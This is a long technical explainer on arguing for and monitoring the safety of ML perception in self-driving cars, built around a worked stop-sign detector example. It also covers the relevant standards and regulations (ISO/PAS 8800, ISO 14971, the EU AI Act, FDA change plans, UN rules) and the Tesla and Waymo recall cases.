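According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires an argument for "the effectiveness of the chosen combination of architectural and development measures". The argument must cover the combination, so separate test reports on the retraining and the map wouldn't satisfy this requirement. Neither would show how many signs the detector and the map both miss.

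Hawkins builds his argument in five parts as development proceeds: the requirements from the vehicle, the requirements for the model, the data, the training and choice of the model, and the verification. This seems better than writing the argument at the end, when adding a missing test is expensive and the team has a strong incentive to decide the test isn't needed. He assumes that other work deals with hardware failures and with systematic faults in the computer that runs the model, so the argument for the whole car has to include that work.

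### The missing premise in the box-enlargement study

Even an argument for a very simple safety measure can look complete and still have a gap, as Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) found in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*.

Their detector draws boxes around pedestrians, and some boxes don't cover the whole person. The usual metric, intersection over union, is a poor guide to whether this is dangerous. A box that leaves out a pedestrian's arm can score above 0.5, but a car that treats everything outside the box as free road might hit the arm. A box that is far too large can score below 0.5, even though the car would keep well clear of the person. Cheng and colleagues therefore call a detection safe if the predicted box fully contains the box drawn by a human labeller.

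They didn't try to train a perfect detector. In 2021 the best detectors reached a mean average precision of only 78.5% on COCO, a standard set of test images. Instead they enlarged every box after the detector had drawn it, in three steps:

1. For each box in the training data that doesn't cover its label, measure how much wider and taller it would have to be.
2. Take the largest of these factors. In their illustration, three boxes need to be 1.9, 1.8 and 1.0 times as wide and 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0 times as tall, so the factors are 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height.
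3. While the car is driving, enlarge every predicted box by these factors.

The argument for this measure was that the enlarged box will cover the pedestrian on the road because it covers the label in every training image and the training data faithfully represent the conditions in which the car will drive. Most readers would probably accept this.

The researchers then translated the argument into logical formulas and checked it with PVS, a program for constructing and verifying proofs. They gave the premise about representative data an extremely strong form, in which anything true of all training images is also true of all images on the road. Even so, the conclusion didn't follow. In simplified notation, the test had shown

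Cover(enlarged box, label)

but the conclusion required

Cover(enlarged box, pedestrian)

The argument lacked the premise that the labels cover the pedestrians. If an annotator leaves a pedestrian's legs out of the label, the enlarged box can cover the whole label and still miss the legs. The proof also needed a rule that people take for granted: if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C. With these two additions, PVS accepted the argument. The enlarged box covers the label and the label covers the pedestrian, so the box covers the pedestrian in every training image. The premise about representative data extends this to the road.

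The proof guarantees its conclusion only if its premises are true. Cheng and colleagues chose a strong premise about the data to keep the example easy to understand, and a single pedestrian on the road who needs a factor of 1.95 would refute it. They advise allowing for variation beyond the largest factor measured. Enlarging the boxes also can't help when the detector misses a pedestrian completely, because there is no box to enlarge. Each enlarged box has 1.9 × 1.2 ≈ 2.3 times its original area, so the car will sometimes treat free road as blocked, but Cheng and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens.

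A follow-up, *Unaligned but Safe* (2022), replaces the measured factor with a calculated one. If the intersection over union never falls below some minimum, that minimum determines how much to enlarge the predicted box so that it always covers the label. For example, a box of the right height that covers only the left half of a pedestrian has an intersection over union of 0.5. If it is widened evenly on both sides, it has to become three times as wide to cover the whole person. The calculation doesn't depend on which errors occurred in the training data, but somebody still has to show that the intersection over union stays above the minimum on the road.

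The missing premise is easy to write down once somebody has noticed it. Hawkins requires every labelled box in the data to contain the entire sign, even if something hides part of it. His developers train the annotators and check a random sample of the labels. These measures are sensible, but they support a weaker statement than the proof needs. By the 3/n rule, a sample of 300 labels without a mistake shows only that at most about 1% are wrong. In a dataset of 52,000 labels, around 500 boxes could still cut off part of a sign.

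The stop-sign argument has a similar gap. Its claim is about the signs on the road, but its evidence covers only the signs on a list. If the second drive, in clear weather, missed any signs, the list is incomplete.

### What confidence scores can and can't add

Some methods calculate a numerical confidence in an argument's top-level claim. Engineers score how much they trust each piece of evidence, and a rule combines the scores. Some of these methods use Bayesian networks, and others use Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets engineers divide belief among "true", "false" and "don't know".

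The box study shows a weakness in this approach. Engineers who were completely sure of the two original premises would have scored each at 100%, and the rule could have returned 100% for a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Cheng and colleagues infer that a combined score is only an upper bound. More precisely, it seems to be an upper bound on the support this argument provides, because the conclusion might still be true for other reasons.

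Suppose the stop-sign team is 95% confident in its test result for fog, 95% confident in the one for other weather, and 70% confident that about 5% of signs stand in fog. The argument needs all three. If the doubts are independent, the combined confidence is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.70 ≈ 63%

If the team then realises that its list of real signs may be incomplete, and is only 80% confident in the list, the figure drops to 51%. The argument was just as weak before the team noticed this problem, but it scored higher, so a team can improve its score by overlooking problems.

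Such scores can still help a team decide where to spend its money. In this example, weather records that raised confidence in the share of foggy signs from 70% to 90% would lift the total from 63% to 81%. More test drives that raised confidence in the fog result from 95% to 99% would lift it only to 66%. This conclusion would hold even if the scores were fairly inaccurate. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) mentions this use, and also comparing versions of an argument. But it also cites a study by Graydon and Holloway, who found that these methods "require further validation" before anyone should use them to help decide whether to deploy a critical system.

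Quantitative methods for assessing confidence in an assurance case also take extra effort, which has kept practitioners from adopting them, according to *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026). The paper estimates how the effort grows with the size of an argument for three methods. Certus had the most complex decisions in the worst case but took less effort on average than Bayesian networks or Dempster-Shafer theory. More practitioners might use an easier method, but this wouldn't make its scores more accurate.

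An alternative is to collect "defeaters", the engineering term for doubts that could undermine a claim or its evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to advanced AI models. In this method, the team first builds a positive case from logically valid steps, then looks for defeaters and tries to resolve them. In the stop sign example, one defeater is that the testers may have overlooked signs hidden by fog, which a second drive in clear weather resolves. Another is that the map contains no temporary signs, which nobody has resolved. A list of unresolved defeaters is probably more useful to the manager who has to approve the release than a confidence of 63%.

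### The decision on fog

The overall miss rate depends on which figures the team puts into the calculation. All rows below assume that 5% of signs stand in fog:

| Figures used | Miss rate in fog | Miss rate elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimates | 1.2% | 0.11% | 0.16% |
| Upper limit for fog | 1.8% | 0.11% | 0.195% |
| Upper limit for fog, allowing for signs from the same drive | 2.3% | 0.11% | 0.22% |
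| Upper limits for both | 1.8% | 0.17% | 0.25% |

The miss rates in fog and outside it are both estimates. The rate outside fog is based on only 20 misses, and it applies to 95% of the signs. With the upper limits for both rates, the total is a quarter above the permitted rate. A team that has spent months on fog might well stop too early, at the second row, which uses the upper limit only for fog and gives a total just under 0.2%.

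The last row is somewhat too pessimistic, because both rates are unlikely to be at the top of their ranges at once. A common approximation adds the two margins like the short sides of a right-angled triangle. The margin for fog contributes 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 percentage points and the margin elsewhere 0.95 × 0.06 = 0.057, so together they make

√(0.03² + 0.057²) ≈ 0.064

Adding this to the best estimate gives about 0.23%, which is still too high. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim, although the claim may well be true.

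Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from clear weather. To reduce it by testing alone, the team would need results for more than 100,000 signs outside fog instead of 18,000, and the miss rate would have to stay at 0.11%. It would take much less work to check how many of the 20 missed signs are on the map, which the team has so far tested only in fog. If the map contains 14 of them, then 6 of 18,000 signs are missing from both sources, with an upper limit of about 0.07%. The total then falls to about 0.16%, even if the team uses the upper limits for both conditions. The team has to use the version of the map from the time of the drives, because somebody may have added the missed signs since.

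This would meet the overall limit, but in fog the car would still miss one in five temporary signs at roadworks. A manufacturer would probably find it hard to defend that rate to the people working there.

The team could reasonably release the cars now for driving outside fog only. The miss rate there is 0.11%, and even its upper limit of 0.17% is below 0.2%. Before allowing driving in fog, the team would have to check the map against the 20 misses and find a measure for roadworks, such as avoiding routes with roadworks in fog. Hawkins similarly mentions that if verification shows that the model can't meet its requirements, the developers may renegotiate them so that the system only has to operate up to a certain level of fog. The restricted release still needs its own argument covering what the car does when fog forms during a trip.

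### Questions for an assessor

An assessor who receives the finished argument can't repeat all the tests, but a few questions will find many of the weak points:

- Does the evidence concern the same thing as the claim? In the box study, the evidence was about labels and the claim about pedestrians. If the team recorded its foggy drives on the coast, it has to explain why the results apply to a river valley.
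- Where did the team use an upper limit, and where only a best estimate? It should have a reason for the difference other than the result.
- Which assumption would reverse the decision if it were wrong? Without the map check outside fog, even the best estimates exceed the limit once more than about 8% of signs stand in fog. The manufacturer expects 5%, so the assessor should ask where that number came from.
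- Did the team test the versions that it is going to release? A new confidence cut-off or a smaller map can invalidate the results.
- Which people are worst protected, and does the argument mention them?
- Which objection came closest to stopping the release?

The assessor should preferably not report to the person who set the release date.

### Medical devices

Makers of medical devices have long had to answer some of these questions. Their main standard for managing risk is ISO 14971, which also covers software that is itself a medical device. ISO (2019) published the current edition and confirmed it in 2025. The standard requires manufacturers to verify that they have carried out a measure and, separately, that it works. They must also check whether the measure creates new risks or changes existing ones.

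Suppose a program that marks fractures on X-ray images often misses small wrist fractures. The manufacturer adds a message that asks the doctor to look at wrist images again. Engineers can verify that the message appears on every wrist image in the released version, but this doesn't show that it helps doctors find more fractures. To test that, the manufacturer needs to compare how doctors read images with and without the message. It also has to consider whether doctors will look less carefully at images without a message and so miss more ankle fractures.

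Separating the two checks prevents the common mistake of ticking off a measure just because it exists. The record for the foggy images also separates them, with a requirement and a metric. According to BSI's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, the process also includes monitoring how effective the measures are.

Hospitals may need to make their own judgement after the manufacturer's. In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022) argue that hospitals share the responsibility, since bad outcomes often result from the way people work with a device rather than from a technical failure. They recommend a method developed for radiotherapy. A clinic maps every step of its process, analyses the steps with FMEA and fault trees, introduces checks against the largest risks, and repeats this until the risk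 of the whole process is acceptable. To do this, the clinic needs to know how the manufacturer tested the software. Mercolli and colleagues would like clinics to see the risk evaluations behind a device's approval as well.

### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will turn some of this into law. Article 9, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in its current form, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks throughout the life of the system. The measures they choose must make the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The order of preference is the familiar one of design first, then protection, then information and training. Providers must also test the system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand, so they cannot adjust the target after seeing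 the results.

No provider has to comply with Article 9 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product safety law. The National Law Review gives medical devices as an example.

Article 9 won't apply directly to the stop-sign detector. The Act lists cars and aircraft among the products to which only a few of its articles apply, and leaves the detailed requirements to the rules for each sector. In aviation, for instance, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules on AI safety components. The 2026 regulation moved machinery to the same list. The Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules, which are to apply by 2 August 2028.

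A maker of medical devices can combine the work for Article 9 with the risk management it already does under other EU law. The Commission must publish guidelines on this by 1 August 2027. By 2 August 2027, it must also specify where existing product law protects people well enough to limit some of the Act's requirements.

Article 9 gives no number for an acceptable risk, so manufacturers will still have to derive a limit and argue that they meet it. Assessing each hazard separately should make it harder to hide a serious problem in a good average, but this depends largely on how finely the manufacturer divides the hazards. If the maker of the X-ray program lists "missed fracture" as a single hazard, the overall figure can look excellent even if the program misses most broken wrists.

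## Deciding when a measure must be changed

A measure can stop being good enough even if nobody touches it. On the best estimates so far, the car misses 1.2% of stop signs in fog and 0.11% elsewhere. With 5% of signs in fog, the overall miss rate is about 0.16%, within the limit of 0.2%. Suppose the river valley gets foggier and the share rises to 10% (all figures in this example are invented):

0.10 × 1.2% + 0.90 × 0.11% ≈ 0.22%

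The cars now exceed the limit, although the detector and the map work as well as before in every kind of weather. Repeating the old tests wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would give the same miss rates. The further the overall miss rate is below the limit, the more change a measure can withstand. If the map also supplies 14 of the 20 signs that the detector missed outside fog, the overall miss rate is only about 0.15% when 10% of signs are in fog, and the cars would exceed the limit only if that share rose above about 14%.

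### Events that call for a review

| Event | Example | How the team can notice it |
|---|---|---|
| The error recurs | More than 1.9% of signs in fog go unregistered | Regular checks of recorded drives, complaints |
| A new triggering condition appears | Smoke from a forest fire hides signs | Misses that none of the listed conditions explains |
| Operating conditions shift | More fog, or a new area with many roadworks | Weather records, route logs |
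| Someone replaces a sensor or model | The camera supplier switches to another lens | Notices from purchasing, suppliers and developers |
| An assumption proves false | The map is months older than the team assumed | A check on each assumption in the assurance argument |
| The measure causes new harm | Cars brake for removed signs and get hit from behind | Reports of collisions and hard braking, compared with the period before the measure |

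A replaced part should be the easiest of these to notice, since somebody in the company ordered it, but the safety team has to be told. The team may also overlook how the new part affects other components. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives a hypothetical example from a hospital. One program estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another, on the ward, uses the estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm. The maker of the first program recalibrates it on more patients, which makes it more accurate. The ward program is unchanged, but it may perform worse because the estimates it now receives are unlike those it was tested on. A retrained stop-sign detector that reports higher confidence could cause the same problem for a tracker or monitor that uses its output.

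New triggering conditions are harder to notice because no category exists for them. If a team sorts misses by rain, fog and glare, misses caused by smoke may end up under "fog" or "other". Regularly looking through the "other" images helps, even when there are only a few.

Some changes are too gradual to count as an event, so Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800, on operation, seems right to provide for routine reviews too. ISO's public contents list gives that clause a separate heading for "continual, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument".

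### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products, connects data from the road with the assurance argument (or "safety case"). According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), the standard requires safety performance indicators (SPIs). For each SPI, the team measures something about the product in use, compares the result with a threshold, and links the outcome to a particular claim in its argument. If the value crosses the threshold, the team can no longer assume the claim is true. The detector's average confidence, displayed on an office screen, is not an SPI because it has no threshold and no claim depends on it.

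The stop-sign team can derive its indicators from the claims and assumptions in its own argument:

| Claim or assumption | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The car registers enough signs in fog | Checked signs in fog that both detector and map missed | Set by the sequential test below |
| About 5% of signs stand in fog | Share of signs passed in fog over the last 12 months | 7% |
| All cars have the camera used in the tests | Cars with a different camera | One car |
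| The map is up to date | Permanent signs that cars detect but the map lacks | 5 per 1,000 signs |
| The map rarely causes needless stops | Stops for signs that workers have removed | 2 per 1,000 signs |

The fog threshold comes from the calculation of the overall miss rate. Without the map's help outside fog, the cars exceed the limit once about 8% of signs stand in fog, so an alarm at 7% leaves the team some time to react. The team counts over 12 months because a monthly figure would raise the alarm every November. But a yearly figure changes slowly. If fog doubled overnight and were equally common all year, the yearly share would take nearly five months to reach 7%. Comparing each month with the same month in earlier years would reveal the change sooner.

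The team should set the thresholds before release and write down who will do what when the cars cross one. Once the cars are on the road, a threshold that is about to stop the service will look too strict to the people who run it.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) uses measurements from operation to revise the risk assessment itself, with an aircraft that taxis autonomously as its example. For the stop sign, this method would mean replacing the assumed 5% with the measured share and recalculating the total, even if no indicator has crossed its threshold.

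### Errors that leave no trace in the field

A car can log a missed sign only if another source on board shows it. In the earlier test, the detector missed 80 signs in fog, and the map supplied 56 of them. Cars on the road could log such cases as disagreements between the detector and the map, but the map check would already have dealt with those errors. The other 24 signs were missing from both, so a car would drive past them and log nothing.

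Such a log can show fewer disagreements even as the car misses more signs. Suppose the map loses a quarter of the 56 signs because nobody maintains it. The logged disagreements fall from 56 to 42, and the signs missing from both sources rise from 24 to 38. An engineer who saw only the log might conclude that the detector had improved.

Accident reports leave out many of the stop signs the detector misses, because the junction is often empty when a car runs one. To find out where the signs are, the team can compare a drive in fog with later drives past the same junction in clear weather, when the detector misses far fewer signs. This also works for temporary signs if they are still there when the fog lifts. It doesn't work for a sign that a branch hides from every car in any weather, so people should also check recordings of some junctions.

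They should choose the drives at random, because many systems save images only after an unusual event, such as hard braking or a low-confidence detection. A car that passes a sign at constant speed and detects nothing would trigger neither rule.

### A test that runs while the cars drive

Suppose the fleet passes 5,000 stop signs in fog each week, and the team checks a random 200 of them. If the team raises the alarm whenever the weekly miss rate in this sample exceeds 1.9%, which means four or more misses, it will have false alarms in about 22% of weeks when the true rate is still 1.2%. If it waits for a year of data instead, it will learn of a real problem far too late.

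A sequential test uses each result as it arrives and combines it with the earlier ones. One of the simplest is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which comes from quality control in factories. The team keeps a score that starts at 0:

- For each sign that the car registered, subtract 1, but never go below 0.
- For each sign that it missed, add 57.
- When the score reaches 250, raise the alarm.

If the car misses the 40th sign, the score jumps from 0 to 57. If it next misses the 75th sign, the 34 signs it registered in between have lowered the score to 23, and the miss raises it to 80. Only misses in fairly quick succession can raise it to 250. Once the score is at 0, it can't go lower, so months of further good results don't delay a later alarm.

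The 57 follows from the two miss rates that the test should tell apart, here the normal rate p₀ = 1.2% and twice that rate, p₁ = 2.4%:

points per miss = ln(p₁ ÷ p₀) ÷ ln((1 − p₀) ÷ (1 − p₁)) = ln 2 ÷ ln(0.988 ÷ 0.976) ≈ 57

Gains and losses balance at a miss rate of about 1.7%. Below this rate the score keeps returning to 0, and above it the score tends to climb.

The choice of 250 is a compromise between false alarms and late ones. These are approximate averages for three possible thresholds:

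| Alarm at a score of | Time between false alarms | Delay after the miss rate doubles | Extra signs missed by the fleet before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1,300 checked signs (6 weeks) | 250 checked signs (9 days) | 75 |
| 250 | 6,000 checked signs (7 months) | 490 checked signs (2½ weeks) | 150 |
| 350 | 23,000 checked signs (2 years) | 740 checked signs (nearly 4 weeks) | 220 |

Raising the threshold from 150 to 350 triples the delay but makes false alarms almost 18 times as rare. The team could also use two thresholds: at 150, an engineer looks at the missed signs, and at 350, the operator stops driving in fog. If nothing is wrong, the checks at 150 would take the engineer perhaps a day every six weeks. Checking 400 signs a week instead of 200 would halve the delays in the table, but it would also double the rate of false alarms unless the team raised the threshold.

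The table assumes that the results are independent. Several misses from one foggy drive would raise the score quickly even if the detector hadn't changed, so the team should include only one sign per drive.

### What to do after an alarm

If the score passes 350 in November, the operator should restrict driving in fog the same day, before anyone knows the cause. If some of the missed signs were not in fog, the restriction has to be wider, and the team can narrow it as it learns more. The headings in Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 follow a similar order, starting with an evaluation of the risk in the field, then countermeasures, and then retraining with new validation, approval and deployment. According to the page numbers in ISO's contents list, the part on retraining is only about a page long, so it probably leaves much of the detail to manufacturers.

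Next, the team looks for the cause. It should first rule out a change in the checks, such as a new annotator who counts signs on side roads. If the misses are real, the team can use the experiments described earlier to choose between possible causes. It then changes the measure, or adds another, and tests the result on signs that it didn't use to find the cause.

Even a version that passes these tests should go to a small part of the fleet first. If 5% of the cars get it, they pass about 250 signs in fog each week. By the 3/n rule, a week without a miss shows only that the miss rate in fog is below about 1.2%. This first stage can reveal serious faults, such as software crashes on older cars, but it can't rule out a small regression.

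Finally, the team has to check on the road whether the change worked, over a period fixed in advance. Otherwise it can stop counting as soon as the results look good. The team could also mistake chance for success. If it checks 200 signs a week and the true miss rate is 1.2%, a week with four or more misses will be followed on average by one with 2.4, even if the team changes nothing. A team that changes something after every bad week will therefore usually see an improvement, even if the changes have no effect.

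For fog, it is better to set a number of signs to check than a number of weeks. Checking 2,000 signs takes ten weeks in a foggy autumn, but if the new version comes out in April, the team may have to wait until winter. The team should therefore also set a deadline for deciding with whatever data it has.

While the restriction is in place, the fleet passes no signs in fog, so the team can't test the new detector there during normal driving. The team can instead send out test cars with safety drivers, or run the detector in the background while people drive the cars. A detector running in the background doesn't control the car, so a miss does no harm, but the team still learns whether the detector registers each sign.

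### What has to be tested again

Retraining invalidates some of the evidence in the assurance argument and leaves the rest intact:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Analysis of hazards, overall limit | Still valid |
| Share of signs in fog | Still valid if the data are recent |
| What people can see in foggy images | Still valid with the same camera |
| Miss rates and false reports in every condition | Repeat |
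| Confidence cut-off | Set again, before the new tests |
| Coverage of the map | Repeat with the new detector's misses |
| Monitor that uses values inside the network | Adjust and test again |
| The car's response to deleted signs | Still valid if the new detector doesn't lose signs for longer than the deletions lasted |

Similarly, according to CERRE, the European Commission's "Blue Guide" to EU product rules says that after a substantial modification, manufacturers needn't repeat tests on aspects that the modification didn't affect. This rule is easy to apply to a machine that has a new guard but keeps its old motor. It is harder to apply to a neural network, because retraining usually adjusts values throughout the network, and nobody can tell from those adjustments alone which conditions are unaffected. In the earlier example, training on foggy images made the detector worse in half-light,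 so the team should repeat every test of the detector's performance, though it can keep its hazard analysis.

Retesting is less work than it sounds if the team has kept its recordings. It can run the new detector on the old drives overnight and compare the misses with the map as it was at the time. It should also add some new drives, because repeated use makes a test set less reliable.

If the team replaces the camera, the old recordings don't show what the new one would have seen, even if the detector is unchanged. The team has to collect new images in fog or show that both cameras retain the same contrast. It also has to restart the test of what people can see in the images.

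### Change plans for medical devices in the US

Regulators usually assess a product at one point in time and expect it to stay largely the same, which doesn't suit software that its maker wants to retrain. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires the maker of a medical device to apply again before making a significant change. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that a 2022 law created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises it, the maker can make the planned changes without applying each time.

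FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025, is the current guidance for AI devices and isn't binding. It recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. In a webinar on the previous version, from December 2024, FDA staff said that before each change a maker has to check that the change is in the plan, and that it followed the planned methods and met the performance criteria (transcript in FDA's *Final Guidance*, 2025). If both conditions are met, the maker documents the change and can go ahead. If not, it will probably need a new application.

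One example is a program that highlights possible cancers in images taken with an imaging drug. The plan for changing the program allows its maker to speed it up through retraining, provided that its sensitivity and specificity (the shares of diseased and healthy cases that it classifies correctly) don't fall below a set level. A retrained version that is 20% faster and otherwise equivalent needs no new application, but a version for a different dose of the drug does, because the plan didn't include that change.

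FDA also wants makers to compare each changed version with the original device and to consider the combined effect of all changes. This is valuable because a maker who compared each version only with the one before might never notice a gradual decline. For example, if a program's sensitivity fell by half a percentage point with each of ten updates, it would drop from 95% to 90%.

Few makers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found them for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the researchers call this a possible missed opportunity and suspect unidentified barriers. One barrier may be that makers have to describe a change specifically enough for FDA to judge it, often long before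 they know which errors will occur. They can easily write a plan to retrain on images from new scanners, but they can't plan for a triggering condition they haven't discovered.

A maker also can't tell from a change plan when its device has got worse. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has told FDA to report whether it needs new powers to oversee how AI devices perform after release, and in September 2025 FDA asked the public for ways to measure that performance.

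FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* proposes similar plans for devices without AI. This guidance was still a draft in May 2026, although FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed it among guidances to finalise in the fiscal year ending that September.

### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". According to CERRE, a modification is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial.

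As in the US, a provider can avoid a new assessment by planning changes in advance. Providers have to decide how widely to define those changes, since a wide definition means more work at the start but a narrow one means new assessments later. It is still unclear which changes count as substantial. CERRE asks, for example, whether retraining a recruitment program on the latest year of applications counts if its accuracy shifts slightly between groups of applicants. The Commission was still working on guidelines in June 2026. A customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, so a hospital that retrains a purchased program on its own patients' data could become responsible for the assessment.

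The EU AI Act may discourage providers from making older systems safer. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Act will apply to high-risk systems already in service before the postponed deadlines only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A provider could therefore avoid the Act's duties by leaving an old model alone, even if retraining would make it safer. Other safety laws may still require a repair.

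### UN rules for cars

The AI Act leaves detailed requirements for cars to vehicle law, which in much of the world means UN regulations. The EU, Britain and Japan apply many of them. The United States doesn't, because manufacturers there certify their own vehicles.

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, requires manufacturers to have a certified process for managing software updates and to determine before each update whether it affects anything an authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer must notify the authority, which decides whether to extend the existing approval or require a new one. The regulation has no counterpart to the FDA's change plans, so approval for one round of retraining doesn't cover the next.

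UN Regulation No. 157 requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents after sale, but it covers only cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways and similar roads. Those roads have no stop signs, so the regulation wouldn't cover the car in the example. The UN forum for vehicle regulations planned to adopt a broader regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026, and a manufacturer would have to check whether its country applies it.

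If a retrained detector needs approval, the ban on driving in fog may have to last until the authority decides. The manufacturer should allow for this delay when it estimates how many days of service it can accept losing to fog.

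## What recalls and corrective updates have shown

The stop-sign detector's miss rates were invented. Real figures, which are much messier, become public when a regulator checks whether a company's repair worked. In the United States, a carmaker that finds a safety defect files a recall report. If the defect is in software, the remedy is usually an update that the cars download. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, can then open a "recall query" to check whether the remedy was adequate. It has opened one for Tesla and one for Waymo.

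### Tesla: keeping drivers attentive

Tesla's Autopilot steers within the lane and keeps a distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and step in if Autopilot doesn't respond to an obstacle. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It set aside about half of them, for example because data were missing or another driver was at fault. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the other 467 fell into three groups: the Tesla hit something in its path, lost grip on a slippery road, or stayed on cruise control after the driver had switched off the automatic steering without noticing.

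The driver's inattention was the most important error. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that investigators could determine how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten seconds in 19. These drivers had met Tesla's criteria for attentiveness, so the car's monitoring failed to detect that they weren't watching the road.

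NHTSA's explanation was that people trusted Autopilot because it did so much of the driving and was so easy to switch on, but its checks on their attention were too weak for that level of trust. The agency based this on crash records and a comparison with other makers' systems, so it is a well-supported inference, but no experiment has confirmed it. Tesla wrote in its recall report that the controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", but entered only "NR" in the field for the cause.

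The recall, filed on 12 December 2023, covered 2,031,220 cars and made five changes:

- Drivers could choose to switch Autopilot on with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With this setting, overriding the steering also switches off the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably.
- Attention checks became stricter near traffic controls away from highways.
- Monitoring increased just after a driver switched Autopilot on.
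- Drivers who repeatedly failed the attention checks lost Autopilot for a week.
- On two models, the warning text became larger and moved higher up the screen.

None of these changes deals directly with slippery roads, which accounted for nearly a third of the 467 crashes. Tesla released a separate update to address hydroplaning, and NHTSA asked why it wasn't part of the recall.

On 25 April 2024 the agency opened its query, described in NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). By then it knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update:

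| Type of crash | January 2018 to August 2022 | August 2022 to August 2023 | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 9 |
| Lost grip | 53 | 92 | 6 |
| Steering switched off unnoticed | 55 | 56 | 5 |
| Total | 251 | 216 | 20 |

In the last full year before the recall, there were about 17 such crashes a month. In the four and a half months between the recall and the query, there were between four and five a month. This fall of almost three quarters is a poor estimate of the effect, because the last column includes only cars that had installed the update, and not every car got it at once. The count was also preliminary.

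Unnoticed loss of steering made up 22% of the crashes in the first period, 26% in the second and 25% after the update. If the one-pull setting had worked well, that share should have dropped, unless the other changes reduced the other crashes just as much. Five crashes are far too few to show whether it worked, but a weak effect would be unsurprising because the setting was off by default in cars already on the road.

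NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, gave other reasons for doubt. NHTSA's testers covered the cabin camera and found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The same may be true in cars without a cabin camera. The testers also found that a driver could change the one-pull setting while driving. Tesla had also adjusted the sensitivity of the new monitoring after releasing it, so crashes after the update occurred under more than one version.

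The agency then asked Tesla to report the miles driven each week with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update. With these figures, NHTSA could calculate crashes per million miles instead of crashes per month. That rate would still be rough because, according to NHTSA, Tesla learns automatically about few crashes other than those in which an airbag or similar device fires, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police record. The suspensions could also lower the crash rate per mile by keeping careless drivers off Autopilot, even if the warnings work no better than before. That would still be a benefit, but not the one the warnings were meant to bring.

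For each of the five changes, NHTSA also asks in the letter whether Tesla had calculated a "predicted effectiveness percentage" for crashes, and how. The wording suggests that NHTSA hadn't seen such a figure. Without one, it is hard to say how many crashes after the update would have counted as failure.

By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is 98.8% of the recalled cars, an excellent result for a recall, but it measures only installation. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion on whether the remedy worked.

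### Waymo: driving past school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

Waymo's account of the cause, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), is much more specific than Tesla's. The software has a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the school bus, and the car moved on to clear the road. The feature was older than the release and hadn't caused this behaviour before, so this was a regression in which a change to one component caused errors in another that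 used its output.

Waymo found the first known case, from 22 September, through its own monitoring. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Under the new software, staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over moving out of the way. Eight weeks from the first case to a complete update is fast. Waymo reports 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions. It also says validation of the update was successful, but the recall report contains no test results or target.

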